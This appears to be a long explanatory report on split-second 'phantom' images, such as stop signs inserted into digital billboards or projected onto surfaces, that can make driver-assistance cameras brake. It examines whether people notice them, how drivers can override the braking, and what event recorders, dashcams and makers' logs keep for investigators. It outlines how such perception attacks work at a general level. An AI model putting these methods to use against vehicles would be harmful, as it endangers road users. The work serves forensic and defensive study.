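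A driver's attention is on the road, and billboards aren't part of the driving task. Strayer, Drews and Johnston (2003) tested something close to this in *Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving*. Drivers in a simulator passed billboards, sometimes while talking on a hands-free phone, and an eye tracker recorded which ones they looked at. They then took a surprise test of which billboards they had seen. They were more than twice as likely to recognise a billboard they had looked at directly if they weren't on the phone when they passed it. Because the test came after the drive, it can't distinguish billboards the drivers never consciously saw from ones they saw and forgot. A witness interview after a braking incident has the same limitation.

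What people expect to see also affects what they notice. Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern (2018), in *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles*, asked people to judge whether photographs of driving situations were safe, and added an extra vehicle to the last one. About 65% missed a motorcycle, and 31% missed a taxi. People don't expect a stop sign inside a hamburger advertisement, which would tend to make it harder to notice. But drivers look for stop signs all the time, and people are generally better at noticing unexpected objects that resemble what they are looking for. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

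#### Changes that escape attention

Change blindness is a failure to notice that something in a scene has changed. Normally, a change produces a small flicker that draws attention to it. An interruption such as a blank screen removes that cue, because everything changes at once. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated a photograph with an altered copy, showing each for 240 milliseconds with an 80-millisecond blank in between. Viewers who knew there was a change took an average of 10.9 seconds to find it when it involved something of minor interest, and 4.7 seconds when it involved something central to the scene. Without the blanks, they needed about 0.9 seconds.

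Eye movements and blinks interrupt vision in much the same way. A driver who looks at a billboard, checks the mirror and looks back may not notice that a sign has appeared or disappeared. The viewers' search times in this experiment show how poorly people keep track of the parts of a scene they aren't attending to. The search times can't be converted into a probability of missing a half-second sign, because the viewers could compare the two pictures repeatedly and a split-second phantom appears only once.

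Inattentional blindness and change blindness affect different witnesses. A driver concentrating on traffic may never become aware of the sign (inattentional blindness). A passenger idly watching the screen may see a stop sign in it but not realise that it wasn't there before (change blindness), so the sign seems to be part of the advertisement.

### Connecting the image with the braking

Someone who sees and remembers the sign may still not suspect that it caused the car to brake, because they know it is only a picture. According to Kaspersky, people can very easily tell projected phantoms from real objects by their distorted perspective, uneven edges and unnatural colours. A driver who sees a stop sign in an advertisement has no reason to stop for it, and might not expect the car to stop either.

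When a car brakes hard, the people in it look at the road ahead for the cause. By then the sign may already have gone, and if the screen is beside the road, they are looking in the wrong place. They may also assume the cause was something ordinary, such as a shadow or a car in the next lane, since those do sometimes make cars brake.

The vehicle's display can help a driver understand what happened. In the billboard test, the Model X showed a stop sign on its dashboard, so a driver who looked down in time would have learned what the car had detected, though not where. A driver who knew that the road had no stop sign could then tell that the car had made a mistake, even without seeing the phantom. A car that makes an emergency stop for an obstacle may give only a general collision warning, which is much less informative.

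Someone in a crowd can notice an image that most individuals miss, which is one reason to collect witness statements. If 20 people are present and each has a 5% chance of getting through all four steps, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This calculation unrealistically treats the witnesses as independent, when they share the same traffic and distractions. People who watch the screen but don't see the car brake can't connect the two at all.

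### Human and machine reaction times

In the tracker example with the longer settings, the software accepts an object 0.2 seconds after it appears. Human drivers are slower. *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (Green, 2000) reviewed measurements of the time between a signal and the driver's foot pressing the brake. Drivers who expect to brake take about 0.7 to 0.75 seconds. Drivers take about 1.25 seconds to respond to common but unexpected signals, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds to respond to a surprise, such as an object that suddenly enters the road.

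A driver who sees the phantom hardly ever has enough time to prevent the initial braking. To cancel it, the driver has to press the accelerator. Even one who saw the phantom at once, knew that the car might brake for it and was ready to act would presumably press the pedal about 0.75 seconds after it appeared. If the car began to brake at 0.2 seconds with a deceleration of 6 m/s², it would already have lost 3.3 m/s (12 km/h) by then.

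The driver can cut the braking short. The table applies this to the motorway example, in which two cars travel at 108 km/h, 36 m apart, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds. The first driver's reaction time starts when the car begins to brake, and the car is assumed to hold its speed once the driver reacts.

| The first driver overrides after | Speed lost | Smallest gap to the car behind |
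|---|---|---|
| 0.75 s | 16 km/h | 29 m |
| 1.5 s | 32 km/h | 23 m |
| 2.5 s | 54 km/h | 14 m |
| Never (full stop) | 108 km/h | Collision |

Even a slow override prevents the collision in this example. The driver only needs to recognise that the road is clear, which is possible without having seen the phantom. UN Regulation 152 requires that the driver be able to interrupt emergency braking.

Drivers have a good reason to hesitate, though. Automatic braking is useful because it reacts to hazards the driver has missed, so anyone who cancels it at once will sometimes do so in front of a real pedestrian. A careful driver checks the road first, which takes time because it is hard to confirm at a glance that a road is empty. After an unexplained stop, drivers may therefore take closer to the 2.5 seconds that some simulation studies assume than the 0.75 seconds of a driver who is ready for it.

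### Passengers and remote staff

In a driverless car, nobody on board is responsible for watching the road. A passenger who is reading will feel the braking without seeing its cause, while one looking out of the window may get a better view of the billboard than a driver would. Neither can press an accelerator, so the override in the table is unavailable, and if the car has a pull-over button, pressing it would prolong the stop. How long the braking lasts depends on the software alone.

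Remote operators usually help a car after it has become stuck or asked for advice. An operator who connects five seconds after a half-second image has ended will see only an ordinary advertisement and a stationary car in the live video. An operator who was already watching would see the scene after a transmission delay, perhaps at reduced quality, and might be responsible for several cars.

But if the system keeps the video, remote staff can replay it frame by frame, so eye movements, masking and memory no longer limit what they notice. They still need a reason to look at the billboard as well as the lane. The car could give them one by reporting "stop sign detected" with the sign's position in the image. A level 3 car is an intermediate case because the person in the driver's seat may miss the image but can still take over.

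### Whether drivers notice these phantoms

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people notice or understand such brief images while driving. In their *Demo*, Nassi and colleagues describe the advertisement's stop sign as hard to perceive, but they report no trial with people. The abstract of their CCS paper, *Phantom of the ADAS*, mentions no human participants. Their project page asks visitors whether they would take a projected person and road sign for real, but this does not test how people perceive a brief image while driving. An article by Americans for Ben-Gurion University says the group used an algorithm to choose a part of the advertisement that people were unlikely to notice, but it gives no results from viewers to test that prediction.

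Mirsky's claim is therefore an inference from general research on vision. It seems reasonable for a 125-millisecond image, which can disappear before the eyes move to it. It's much less certain for a 500-millisecond image, and "won't even notice at all" is too strong for either duration.

A driving simulator with an eye tracker could settle much of this without exposing anyone to a real sudden stop. Each volunteer would drive with partial automation past several digital billboards and meet one critical event, because a person who has been asked about a strange sign will look for the next one. The experimenters would assign volunteers at random to four groups:

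| | Car brakes | Car does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom shown | Do people see it and give it as the cause? | Do people see it when nothing draws attention to the event? |
| No phantom | What causes do people invent? | How often do people report a sign that was not there? |

The groups without a phantom are needed to measure how often people report a stop sign that was not there. If 10% of them do, then 15% in the phantom group would be weak evidence that anyone saw the phantom. Comparing the groups in the first row would show whether braking makes people forget the image or search their memory for it.

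After the event, the simulator would stop and the experimenter would first ask the driver what happened and why. The experimenter would then ask about the billboard, and finally ask the driver to choose between several signs, one of which had been shown. The eye tracker would record whether the driver had looked at the sign, and the answers would show which drivers remembered it and which also named it as the cause. A driver who identified the sign only in the final question probably saw something but did not connect it with what the car did. Drivers who reported nothing might have missed the sign or forgotten it, so the experimenter should question some within a second or two and others several minutes later.

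The test would need at least two display times, 125 and 500 milliseconds. Each group would need about 96 people to estimate the share who notice the sign, to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. A small trial could easily mislead, because even if none of 30 drivers noticed the sign, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, which is enough for someone on a busy road to notice it.

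## What the vehicle's own records keep

When an image makes a car brake, the car's memory holds the camera frames that show it as they pass to the detector. New frames replace them within a fraction of a second unless another part of the car saves them. Whether anyone can later explain the braking depends on whether the car saved those frames, in what form, and who can read them.

Most vehicle recorders use a ring buffer, a memory that continuously overwrites its oldest content. When a trigger such as a crash occurs, the recorder copies the buffer to permanent storage. If a split-second phantom makes a car brake without a collision, the trigger may never occur, and the buffer soon overwrites the data on speed and braking. Even if that data is saved, it can show that the car braked but not what the camera received, because the recorders in nearly all cars store no images.

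| Record | Trigger for saving | Contents | Rate | Retention | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder (EDR) | Crash or airbag deployment | Speed, pedals, seat belts, airbags | 2 samples a second for 5 s (US cars today) | Locked after an airbag deployment, otherwise a later event may replace it | Owner, and others with consent or a legal exception |
| DSSAD event log | Change of control, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre, collision, fault | Flags with a time | One entry per event | A period set by the rules | Authorised parties |
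| DSSAD time series | Collision or another defined event | Vehicle motion, sensor information, images under the 2026 UN rules | Images from 7 s before to 7 s after | A period set by the rules | Authorised parties |
| Dashcam | Button press or shock | Video | Often 30 frames a second | Minutes to hours unless saved | Owner |
| Maker's logs | Chosen by the maker | Chosen by the maker, sometimes with video | Varies | Chosen by the maker | Maker, and others on request or by court order |

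### What an event data recorder saves

The US federal regulation Part 563 sets the format of data from event data recorders (EDRs). It does not require cars to have a recorder, but a road-safety group told NHTSA that over 99% of vehicles already do. The recorder must save five seconds of data before a crash at two samples a second, or 11 values for each quantity, counting both ends.

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, or 201 values, for vehicles built from September 2027. Manufacturers objected that the change needs more memory and larger capacitors, which power the recorder while it finishes writing data if a crash cuts off the car's electricity. In May 2026, *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the deadline and phased in the requirement. A quarter of each manufacturer's vehicles with recorders must meet the new standard from September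 2028, half from September 2029, three quarters from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that finish or alter other firms' vehicles have until 2033. NHTSA had estimated that the upgrade would cost $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle.

An investigator examining a US car in 2026 will therefore usually find five seconds of data, unless its maker adopted the longer recording early.

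The required data include the car's speed, the accelerator position, and the status of the brakes, driver's seat belt and airbags. If the manufacturer chooses to record steering, anti-lock braking or stability control, the regulation sets the format for those data. It does not list images, detected objects or the reason for braking.

Even the brake entry can mislead. Part 563 defines "service brake, on/off" by whether a device detects that someone pressed the pedal, so when a car brakes by itself, the record may show the brake as off while the speed falls. This could be a sign of automated braking, but an investigator who didn't know the definition might conclude that the car had only coasted, which cannot produce a deceleration of 5 m/s².

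UN Regulation 160, which applies in Europe and elsewhere, has similar limits. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes audio, video, the car's location and identification number, and the date and time of the event from the event data. These exclusions protect privacy, but an investigator cannot use the file alone to place the braking next to a particular billboard or match it to an advertising schedule.

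#### Why braking alone does not trigger it

Under Part 563, a recorder must save its data when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another restraint that works only once deploys. Braking cannot meet the first condition on an ordinary road. At 9 m/s², close to the limit for tyres on dry asphalt, a car loses

9 m/s² × 0.15 s = 1.35 m/s = 4.9 km/h

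in that time. To lose 8 km/h it would have to decelerate at 14.8 m/s², about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity. Only a collision normally does that. The threshold suits a device for studying crashes, but it excludes every phantom stop that ends without one, including the Model X's reactions to the projected pedestrian and the doctored advertisement.

Some collisions also fall below the threshold. EDRs typically record only crashes severe enough to deploy the airbags, and a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a report by the British transport research company TRL. The legal threshold for recording is somewhat lower, but a cyclist weighs so little compared with a car that the impact barely changes the car's speed.

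The recorder can also overwrite data from a minor crash. US rules require it to lock the data if a frontal airbag deploys, but allow a new event to replace the data if none does.

#### Whether five seconds reaches back far enough

In the motorway example, the car behind hit the first car 4.75 seconds after the braking began, at a speed difference of 9 m/s. If the cars weighed the same and did not bounce apart, each would change speed by about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h), which would probably be enough to trigger both recorders.

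The first car's five-second record would begin a quarter of a second before it started to brake, so it would only just include the start of the event. Even that is uncertain, because NHTSA allows the sample times to be off by 0.1 seconds in one direction and one second in the other. The value labelled "five seconds before" might therefore come from four seconds before, when the car had already been braking for 0.75 seconds.

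If a car made a phantom stop and another car hit it ten seconds after it began to brake, a five-second record would show only a stationary vehicle. A 20-second record would also show the approach, the braking and the stop. NHTSA chose the longer period because five-second records of crashes at junctions often left out the manoeuvres that led to the collision. It would help with phantom stops for the same reason.

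### The chance of sampling a short event

A recorder that takes samples at fixed intervals can miss anything that begins and ends between two of them. If an event lasts T seconds, the recorder samples every Δ seconds, and the event begins at a random moment relative to the samples, then

P(at least one sample during the event) = min(1, T ÷ Δ)

Suppose a recorder stores whether the brakes are on at the instant of each sample, and the car brakes for 0.3 seconds. At two samples a second, the samples are 0.5 seconds apart, so the chance of recording the braking is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. At ten samples a second, they are 0.1 seconds apart, so at least one always falls within the braking. NHTSA similarly justifies the faster rate by noting that anti-lock braking and pedal mistakes can start and end in less than half a second.

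The same formula applies to images if the recorder keeps only some of the camera's frames. The table shows how many samples fall within an event at three rates.

| Duration of event | 2 a second | 10 a second | 30 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 0 or 1 (caught 25% of the time) | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 300 ms | 0 or 1 (caught 60% of the time) | 3 | 9 |
| 420 ms | 0 or 1 (caught 84% of the time) | 4 or 5 | 12 or 13 |
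| 500 ms | 1 | 5 | 15 |

A record can show that a car braked without showing exactly how long. If n samples in a row, taken Δ seconds apart, show the brakes on, the braking lasted between (n − 1) × Δ and (n + 1) × Δ seconds. One positive sample at two samples a second could mean anything from a brief touch to almost a full second of braking, while three in a row at ten a second mean between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

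Brief braking is more likely to show up in the recorded speed than in the recorded state of the brakes, because the car is still slower after the braking ends. Braking at 6 m/s² for 0.3 seconds takes 6.5 km/h off the car's speed, and the next sample will show most of that drop even if no sample fell during the braking. But two speed samples a second are too few to distinguish 0.3 seconds of braking at 6 m/s² from half a second at 3.6 m/s².

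A designer can also fix the problem without sampling faster. The recorder can store whether the brakes were on at any time since the last sample, instead of only their state at the instant of sampling. It would then register every pulse, however short, even at two samples a second. The record would not give the pulse's exact duration, but it would show that the car had braked.

### Logs for automated driving

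An EDR records the physics of a crash, whereas a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) is designed mainly to establish whether the human or the software was driving. Chen and Hynd compare the DSSAD to an aircraft's black box. The DSSAD makes a timestamped entry when the automation turns on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a serious fault.

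Such a log is most needed when nobody in the car is driving. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), which recommends a format for such data, notes that the automated system could be the only witness to a collision. It could also be the only witness to a split-second image if the passenger was reading and missed it.

UN Regulation 157 brought the DSSAD into international rules. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the activated system "is in primary control of the vehicle", according to UNECE (the UN Economic Commission for Europe). The regulation treats any demand for a deceleration above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and the DSSAD must log when each one starts and ends. A car that braked at 6 m/s² for a phantom would therefore leave two entries even if nothing hit it, which is more than an EDR would save. A gentler stop at 3 m/s² for a false sign would leave no such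 entry. The entries give the time only to about the nearest second and contain no images.

#### Images in the 2026 rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). Vehicles approved under them must carry a DSSAD (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, lists the new text as UN Regulation 185.

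The most important change for split-second phantoms came late in the drafting, in April 2026, when the working group agreed to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In the motorway example, the phantom appears 0.2 seconds before the braking begins, which is 4.95 seconds before the collision, so the images would show it. The images would not show it if the collision came ten seconds after the braking and nothing earlier had triggered the recording.

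The images may not be clear enough. The day after the adoption, Chen (2026) said in a talk, *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation*, that the resolution investigators need was still being actively debated. The images are meant to let a person reconstruct the scene, not to reproduce everything the driving software received.

Resolution limits how much of a sign inside an advertisement an investigator can make out in a recording. From 15 m away, a 15 cm stop sign spans about 0.57 degrees. A camera that spreads 1,280 pixels over a 60-degree view has about 21 pixels per degree, so the sign would be 12 pixels wide. An investigator might make out a red octagon but not the word on it. If the recorder halved the resolution to save space, the sign would be six pixels wide, little more than a red dot. The car's software might have had a sharper image than the recorded one, so a blurred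 recording cannot prove that the detector had nothing to react to.

Compression can remove more. Video formats save space by storing a complete picture only now and then and recording the frames in between as differences from their neighbours. At low data rates, compression keeps large movements and smooths out small details, so it may smear a sign that fills a corner of a billboard for three or four frames.

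#### What counts as a triggering event

The images help only if an event triggers the DSSAD to save them. Chen and Hynd give a collision and a fallback that the system starts by itself as examples of triggering events, and GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes recording around events such as collisions. A car that brakes hard for a phantom and then drives on may not trigger a recording. The log may contain a flag for the emergency manoeuvre, but the car may not have saved the images from that moment.

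A trigger for hard braking would close this gap, but OICA and CLEPA, the international associations of vehicle makers and parts suppliers, have objected to one for heavy vehicles. Their *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) calls sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for data that the vehicle must store over several months. A lorry brakes hard for many ordinary reasons, and each recording takes up space that might be needed to record a serious crash. This objection applies when both kinds of recording share the same storage. A recorder could reserve part of its memory for collisions and let new recordings of hard braking overwrite old ones in the rest, which would give the driver or operator days or weeks to report an unexplained stop.

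#### Emergency braking as a trigger

The cars in the Ben-Gurion experiments would not have carried a DSSAD even under today's rules, because Autopilot was a level 2 system. For cars like these, changes to the ordinary EDR matter more.

The UN group working on event data recorders (EDRs) is considering proposals to cover emergency braking. One from 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would add provisions for emergency braking and driver assistance to the EDR rules. Another, from OICA and CLEPA, would include emergency braking among the recording triggers and record the time to collision in steps of a tenth of a second. At its February 2026 meeting, the group had still not agreed how long a recording around emergency braking should last, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report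 to GRVA* shows that the group has scheduled its next two rounds of EDR requirements for March 2027 and November 2028.

If the file recorded a time to collision of 1.1 seconds on a road where other evidence showed nothing ahead, the investigator would know that the software had tracked a false object. However, the trigger would save the data when a car made an emergency stop for a projected pedestrian, but not when it made an ordinary stop for a sign, as the Model X did at the McDonald's advertisement.

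#### The United States and China

The United States has no federal requirement for a DSSAD. The engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt IEEE's standard for such systems along with the new EDR rules, and to protect the data with encrypted keys. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the scope of the rule, and said it would keep treating the EDR and the DSSAD as separate systems. It also noted that if the United States voted for a global technical regulation that included a DSSAD, it would have to begin considering one at home.

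China's mandatory standard for recording data in vehicles with automated driving, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. Like the UN rules, it is aimed at automated driving, so a car that only assists the driver may fall outside it.

### Dashcams

When a car stops for no visible reason, a dashcam often has the only footage the driver can get. A typical dashcam records continuously to a memory card and overwrites the oldest files. It protects a clip when the driver presses a button or a motion sensor registers a shock.

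The motion sensor may not respond to hard braking, depending on its setting. The button always works, but the driver has to know there is something worth saving. Someone who blames a shadow for the stop will probably drive on, and the camera will record over the scene within hours. Drivers who want to find out why their car braked should save the video before looking for the cause.

Some cars have a dashcam function that uses the driving cameras. Tesla's keeps about the last hour of video on a storage device in the car, and the driver can save the last ten minutes by touching the screen. The software can also save a clip automatically after a serious event such as an airbag deployment. Ten minutes is long enough to include a split-second event, so the main risk is that nobody saves the clip in time.

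A separate dashcam may miss an attack that affected the car's own camera. Any camera pointing the right way could have filmed a phantom stop sign on a billboard. But the stripes of GhostStripe and the dark images of FLASH depend on the timing of a camera's exposures. A dashcam with different timing might show a normal sign or a bright lamp while the car's camera produced a badly distorted picture, so in these cases an undistorted dashcam video is no evidence that the car's camera worked normally.

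The video also doesn't show how the software interpreted it. An investigator who finds that a stop sign appeared in the advertisement just before the car slowed has a plausible cause. To confirm it, they would need to know that the detector reported the sign and that the car braked because of that report.

### The manufacturer's logs and *Benavides v. Tesla*

The driving software's internal data are the most likely place to find that link. Engineers need detections, tracks and planned movements to fix mistakes, and some manufacturers' cars upload short clips with this information when certain events occur. No general rule governs these logs outside the requirements for a DSSAD. The manufacturer decides what triggers an upload, what it contains and when to delete it, and the car's owner may not know the upload exists.

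*Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Florida, shows how hard such data can be to obtain, even after a death. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove through a T-junction in Key Largo while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. According to the plaintiffs, the car sent a snapshot of the crash, with video and data from the driving software, to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy.

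For years the plaintiffs could not get the snapshot, and Tesla said it did not have the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's computer, and that Tesla then found the file on its own servers. Tesla denied hiding the file and called what happened a mistake. That month the jury found Tesla one third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

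In this case the car failed to stop for a real obstacle, which is the opposite of braking for a phantom. It also crashed violently, which triggered it to save and upload a snapshot. A phantom stop without a collision may leave no snapshot. But the case showed that detailed data from the driving software can exist even when the people who need it have been told it doesn't, and that deleted files may survive for some time on the car's own computer.

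An investigator should write to the manufacturer early and ask it to preserve any clip from the time of the event. The request should name the internal logs specifically, because asking for "the EDR data" will produce a file without images. In a serious case, the owner should also stop using the car until a specialist has copied its memory, since further driving may overwrite what is left.

#### Rights to the data

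In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an EDR the property of the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs consent or must qualify for an exception, such as the one for traffic-safety research that does not identify the owner. The owner still needs a tool to read the data, and Part 563 requires manufacturers to ensure that one is commercially available. The Driver Privacy Act covers only EDR data, so it gives an owner no comparable claim to a video clip on a manufacturer's server.

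The DSSAD should be easier to use, since Chen and Hynd expect the UN rules to require secure access in a standard format. They also describe how the log could establish legal responsibility in Great Britain, where the company behind a self-driving car would be liable if its system was in control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that people could use DSSAD data to settle liability, but that this was not the data's main purpose. That may be one reason the log is more useful for establishing who was driving than for explaining a single mistake.

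### What a sufficient record would contain

To connect a brief image with the braking, an investigator needs a record of each stage from the camera to the brakes. Five items would be enough in a car with a separate detector and tracker.

| Item | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Raw frames | Whether the image reached the camera, where it was and how long it lasted |
| Detections with class, position and confidence | Whether the software took the image for a real object, and in which frames |
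| Track identity | Which detections the tracker joined into one object, and how long it kept that object after the image had gone |
| Reason for braking | Which function requested the braking, and for which track |
| Synchronised clocks | Whether the image came before the braking |

Suppose a billboard shows a stop sign for half a second, and the car's tracker needs six frames to accept an object. At 30 frames per second, the sign would appear in 15 raw frames. The detector's output would list "stop sign" at the same place in most of them, and from the sixth frame the entries would share a track number. A braking request would then include that number. If the track remained after the fifteenth frame, when the raw images showed only a hamburger, the records would also show why the car kept braking after the sign had disappeared.

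The same items would distinguish a phantom from other causes of phantom braking. If a shadow was responsible, the detector would report an object where the frames show a shadow. A radar error would leave a track with no matching detection in the camera images. If the detector reported an object and the frames showed nothing to explain it, engineers would have to examine the software. An EDR file could look identical in all these cases, with the speed falling while the driver's foot was off the brake.

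The clocks need to be accurate to well under 0.2 seconds, because in this example the software accepts the track 0.2 seconds after the sign appears. The sample times in a US EDR can be wrong by up to a second, or 30 frames of video. An investigator comparing EDR data with a dashcam clip might not be able to tell whether the sign appeared before or after the car braked. The simplest solution is for the software to record the camera frame number with every detection, track and braking request, so that their order does not depend on matching separate clocks.

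Investigating some attacks requires additional information. For pulsed light aimed at a camera with temporal HDR, the recorder would have to keep the separate exposures that the camera merges into each frame. For flickering light on a sign, the investigator needs the exposure time and the delay between rows to work out what kind of lamp could have caused the stripes. For models that drive directly from images, the recorder should keep the images and other inputs, the model's commands and the exact software version, so that engineers can rerun the same model on the same images. They could then remove the sign from the frames and check whether the model still brakes.

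Raw frames take a lot of storage, but the amount is manageable if the recorder saves only selected ones. One frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 12 bits per pixel takes 3.1 megabytes. At 30 frames a second, one camera produces 93 megabytes a second, and the 14 seconds in the UN rules would take 1.3 gigabytes. The recorder could use less storage by keeping compressed video for the whole period and raw frames only for the second before the braking request. That second would include all of a half-second image shown just before the car braked, and the raw frames from a hundred such events would take about 9.3 gigabytes per camera.

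If a request for braking triggered the recording, instead of a collision, the car could also save frames from stops that end without a crash. Designers would still have to decide how hard the braking must be. A threshold of 5 m/s² would exclude a comfortable stop for a false sign, while a much lower one would save frames from every stop at a red light. The software could avoid that choice by also saving frames whenever it starts braking for an object that it stops detecting before the car reaches it. This sometimes happens with real pedestrians and signs too, but the manufacturer would probably want to examine those cases anyway.

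## Evidence outside the vehicle and the problem of proof

Even if a car saved no images of a phantom, evidence of it could exist outside the vehicle. On their project page, however, Nassi and colleagues, who demonstrated the attack, list as an advantage over earlier attacks that phantom attacks "do not leave any evidence at the attack scene". They have also claimed, more narrowly, that no physical evidence remains that investigators could use to trace the attacker. Americans for Ben-Gurion University, in its summary of their work, refers only to "little evidence".

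### What stays at the scene

The claim that the display leaves no physical trace on the surface where it appeared is mostly right. A wall or billboard looks the same after the display as before, so police have nothing like a sticker on a stop sign to check for fingerprints.

A printed phantom stays at the scene too. In *bAdvertisement*, the Ben-Gurion group changed a winning number in a lottery advertisement from 35 to 30, because the Mobileye 630 PRO recognises 30 km/h signs but not 35 km/h ones. They attached the print to the back of a car and followed it round a closed car park in a Renault fitted with the device, which reported a 30 km/h limit. In the attack they envisaged, the attacker alters the file before printing and never goes near the road. But the poster would hang in public for the whole campaign, so an investigator could compare it with the design the advertiser approved.

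The researchers call the change unobservable to humans, but anyone can read the number 30. People would just have no reason to know that it used to be 35, or to expect a car to obey it.

The device also reported a 50 km/h limit because of a number already in the original advertisement, so this error needed no tampering. The paper mentions two other ordinary mistakes. One Tesla slowed to a stop for a Burger King sign, and another tried to slow down because it misidentified the moon as a yellow traffic light. An image that remains at the scene can therefore show what a car may have reacted to, but not that anyone intended the reaction.

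### Records that other people hold

A digital billboard is a computer that plays files, and its operator may have several records of what it played. The narrow claim therefore doesn't establish that there is no evidence at all.

Operators of advertising screens commonly keep playback logs because advertisers pay for a certain number of showings and want proof. A log could show which advertisement was on the screen when the car braked, but it usually identifies the advertisement only by name, so it would not reveal an added stop sign. An investigator would need to compare the file that played with the version the advertiser supplied. If the two differ by 15 frames that contain a stop sign, the comparison gives the stop sign's exact position and duration. Access records for the screen's control system could show which account put the altered file there, and when. No such records exist for an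 image projected onto a road or a wall.

Cameras in other cars could have filmed the image itself. If the screen was in view, a dashcam in the following car could capture a half-second image in many frames. The same video would show the first car's brake lights, so an investigator could tell whether the image appeared before the braking without having to match two clocks. If the cars collided, the second driver would also have a good reason to save the clip.

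Shops, petrol stations and road authorities have fixed cameras, but some save only one image a second or none. At one image a second, a camera would record a 500-millisecond sign half the time and a 125-millisecond sign one time in eight. The camera might be more useful for recording what happened before and after, because a projector or drone is there for longer than the image it produces.

The same is true of witnesses. Few may be able to report the image, because most were focused on something else, but they could describe what was on the road, which advertisement was playing and whether anyone nearby was operating equipment, such as the hand-held projector used in the Ben-Gurion tests. A witness can also report an ordinary cause for the braking, such as a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb and back again.

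#### Clusters of braking in one place

A manufacturer that receives data from its cars could look for places where they repeatedly brake for no visible reason. A cluster suggests that something at the location is responsible, but the cause could be the shadow of an overpass or a metal plate in the road. Timing can help distinguish these from a billboard, since a shadow moves with the sun and a billboard's images follow its playing schedule.

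Suppose that a screen cycles through eight advertisements of equal length, and six cars brake there on different days, all during the same advertisement. If the screen had nothing to do with the braking, the first car could have braked during any advertisement, and each of the other five would have had a one-in-eight chance of matching it:

(1/8)⁵ = 1/32,768

This would be good evidence that the advertisement was involved if the maker had already suspected that billboard. But a maker that searched about 33,000 billboards with six brakings each should expect to find one such match by chance. And if the advertisement contains a stop sign, its designer may have put it there, not an attacker. Clusters of brakings can reveal only repeated displays, because a phantom shown once affects only the cars approaching at that moment.

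### How common ordinary errors are

Cars brake for no visible reason far more often than attackers are known to have made them brake. The best-documented case is NHTSA's Tesla investigation, PE22-002. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which opened the investigation, reports 354 complaints in nine months from a population of an estimated 416,000 cars. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed it, covers 695,000 cars and puts the number of complaints at the opening date at 314, without explaining the difference.

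By the official closing date of 29 June 2026, NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints itself and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or 25,900 in total after removing duplicates. None involved a crash or an injury. The total is equivalent to about 37 reports for every 1,000 cars, although some cars may have produced several, because drivers often described repeated braking on a single trip.

The details suggest a fault in the cars. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data matched the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Reports declined after Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022. A software weakness can cause braking wherever the lighting triggers it, but attackers would have had to set up a display at each location.

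Complaint totals are a poor measure of how often cars brake needlessly. Complaints rose around a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation, so the totals partly reflect publicity. Many drivers who lose 10 mph and then press the accelerator probably never complain. NHTSA also noted that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

Errors in automatic emergency braking have been more harmful. When NHTSA expanded an investigation of Honda CR-V and Accord cars in April 2024, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to needless emergency braking. In a separate case, on the Honda Insight and Passport, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists 475 reports for an estimated 295,125 vehicles, with three crashes and eight injuries. Land Line reports that an investigation of Freightliner trucks, opened in May 2023, is still active. It involves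 18 complaints, and some of the trucks stopped completely in their lane.

Investigators of such cases look mainly for ordinary causes. American Honda's response in the CR-V and Accord case lists the details to be given for each incident, including road features such as an overpass or a construction plate, obstructions such as debris or traffic cones, and whether Honda obtained data from the car. The details also include the stored braking event closest to the incident by date and mileage, and whether Honda thought that event was the reported incident. An investigator who suspected a phantom would also need to ask about nearby screens and projections.

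### What companies have to report

In the United States, manufacturers have to report certain crashes, but not every case of unexplained braking. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June and runs for three years from the date of issue. It applies to named companies when a system at level 2 or above was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

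| System in use | Report within five days | Monthly report |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | None for lesser crashes |
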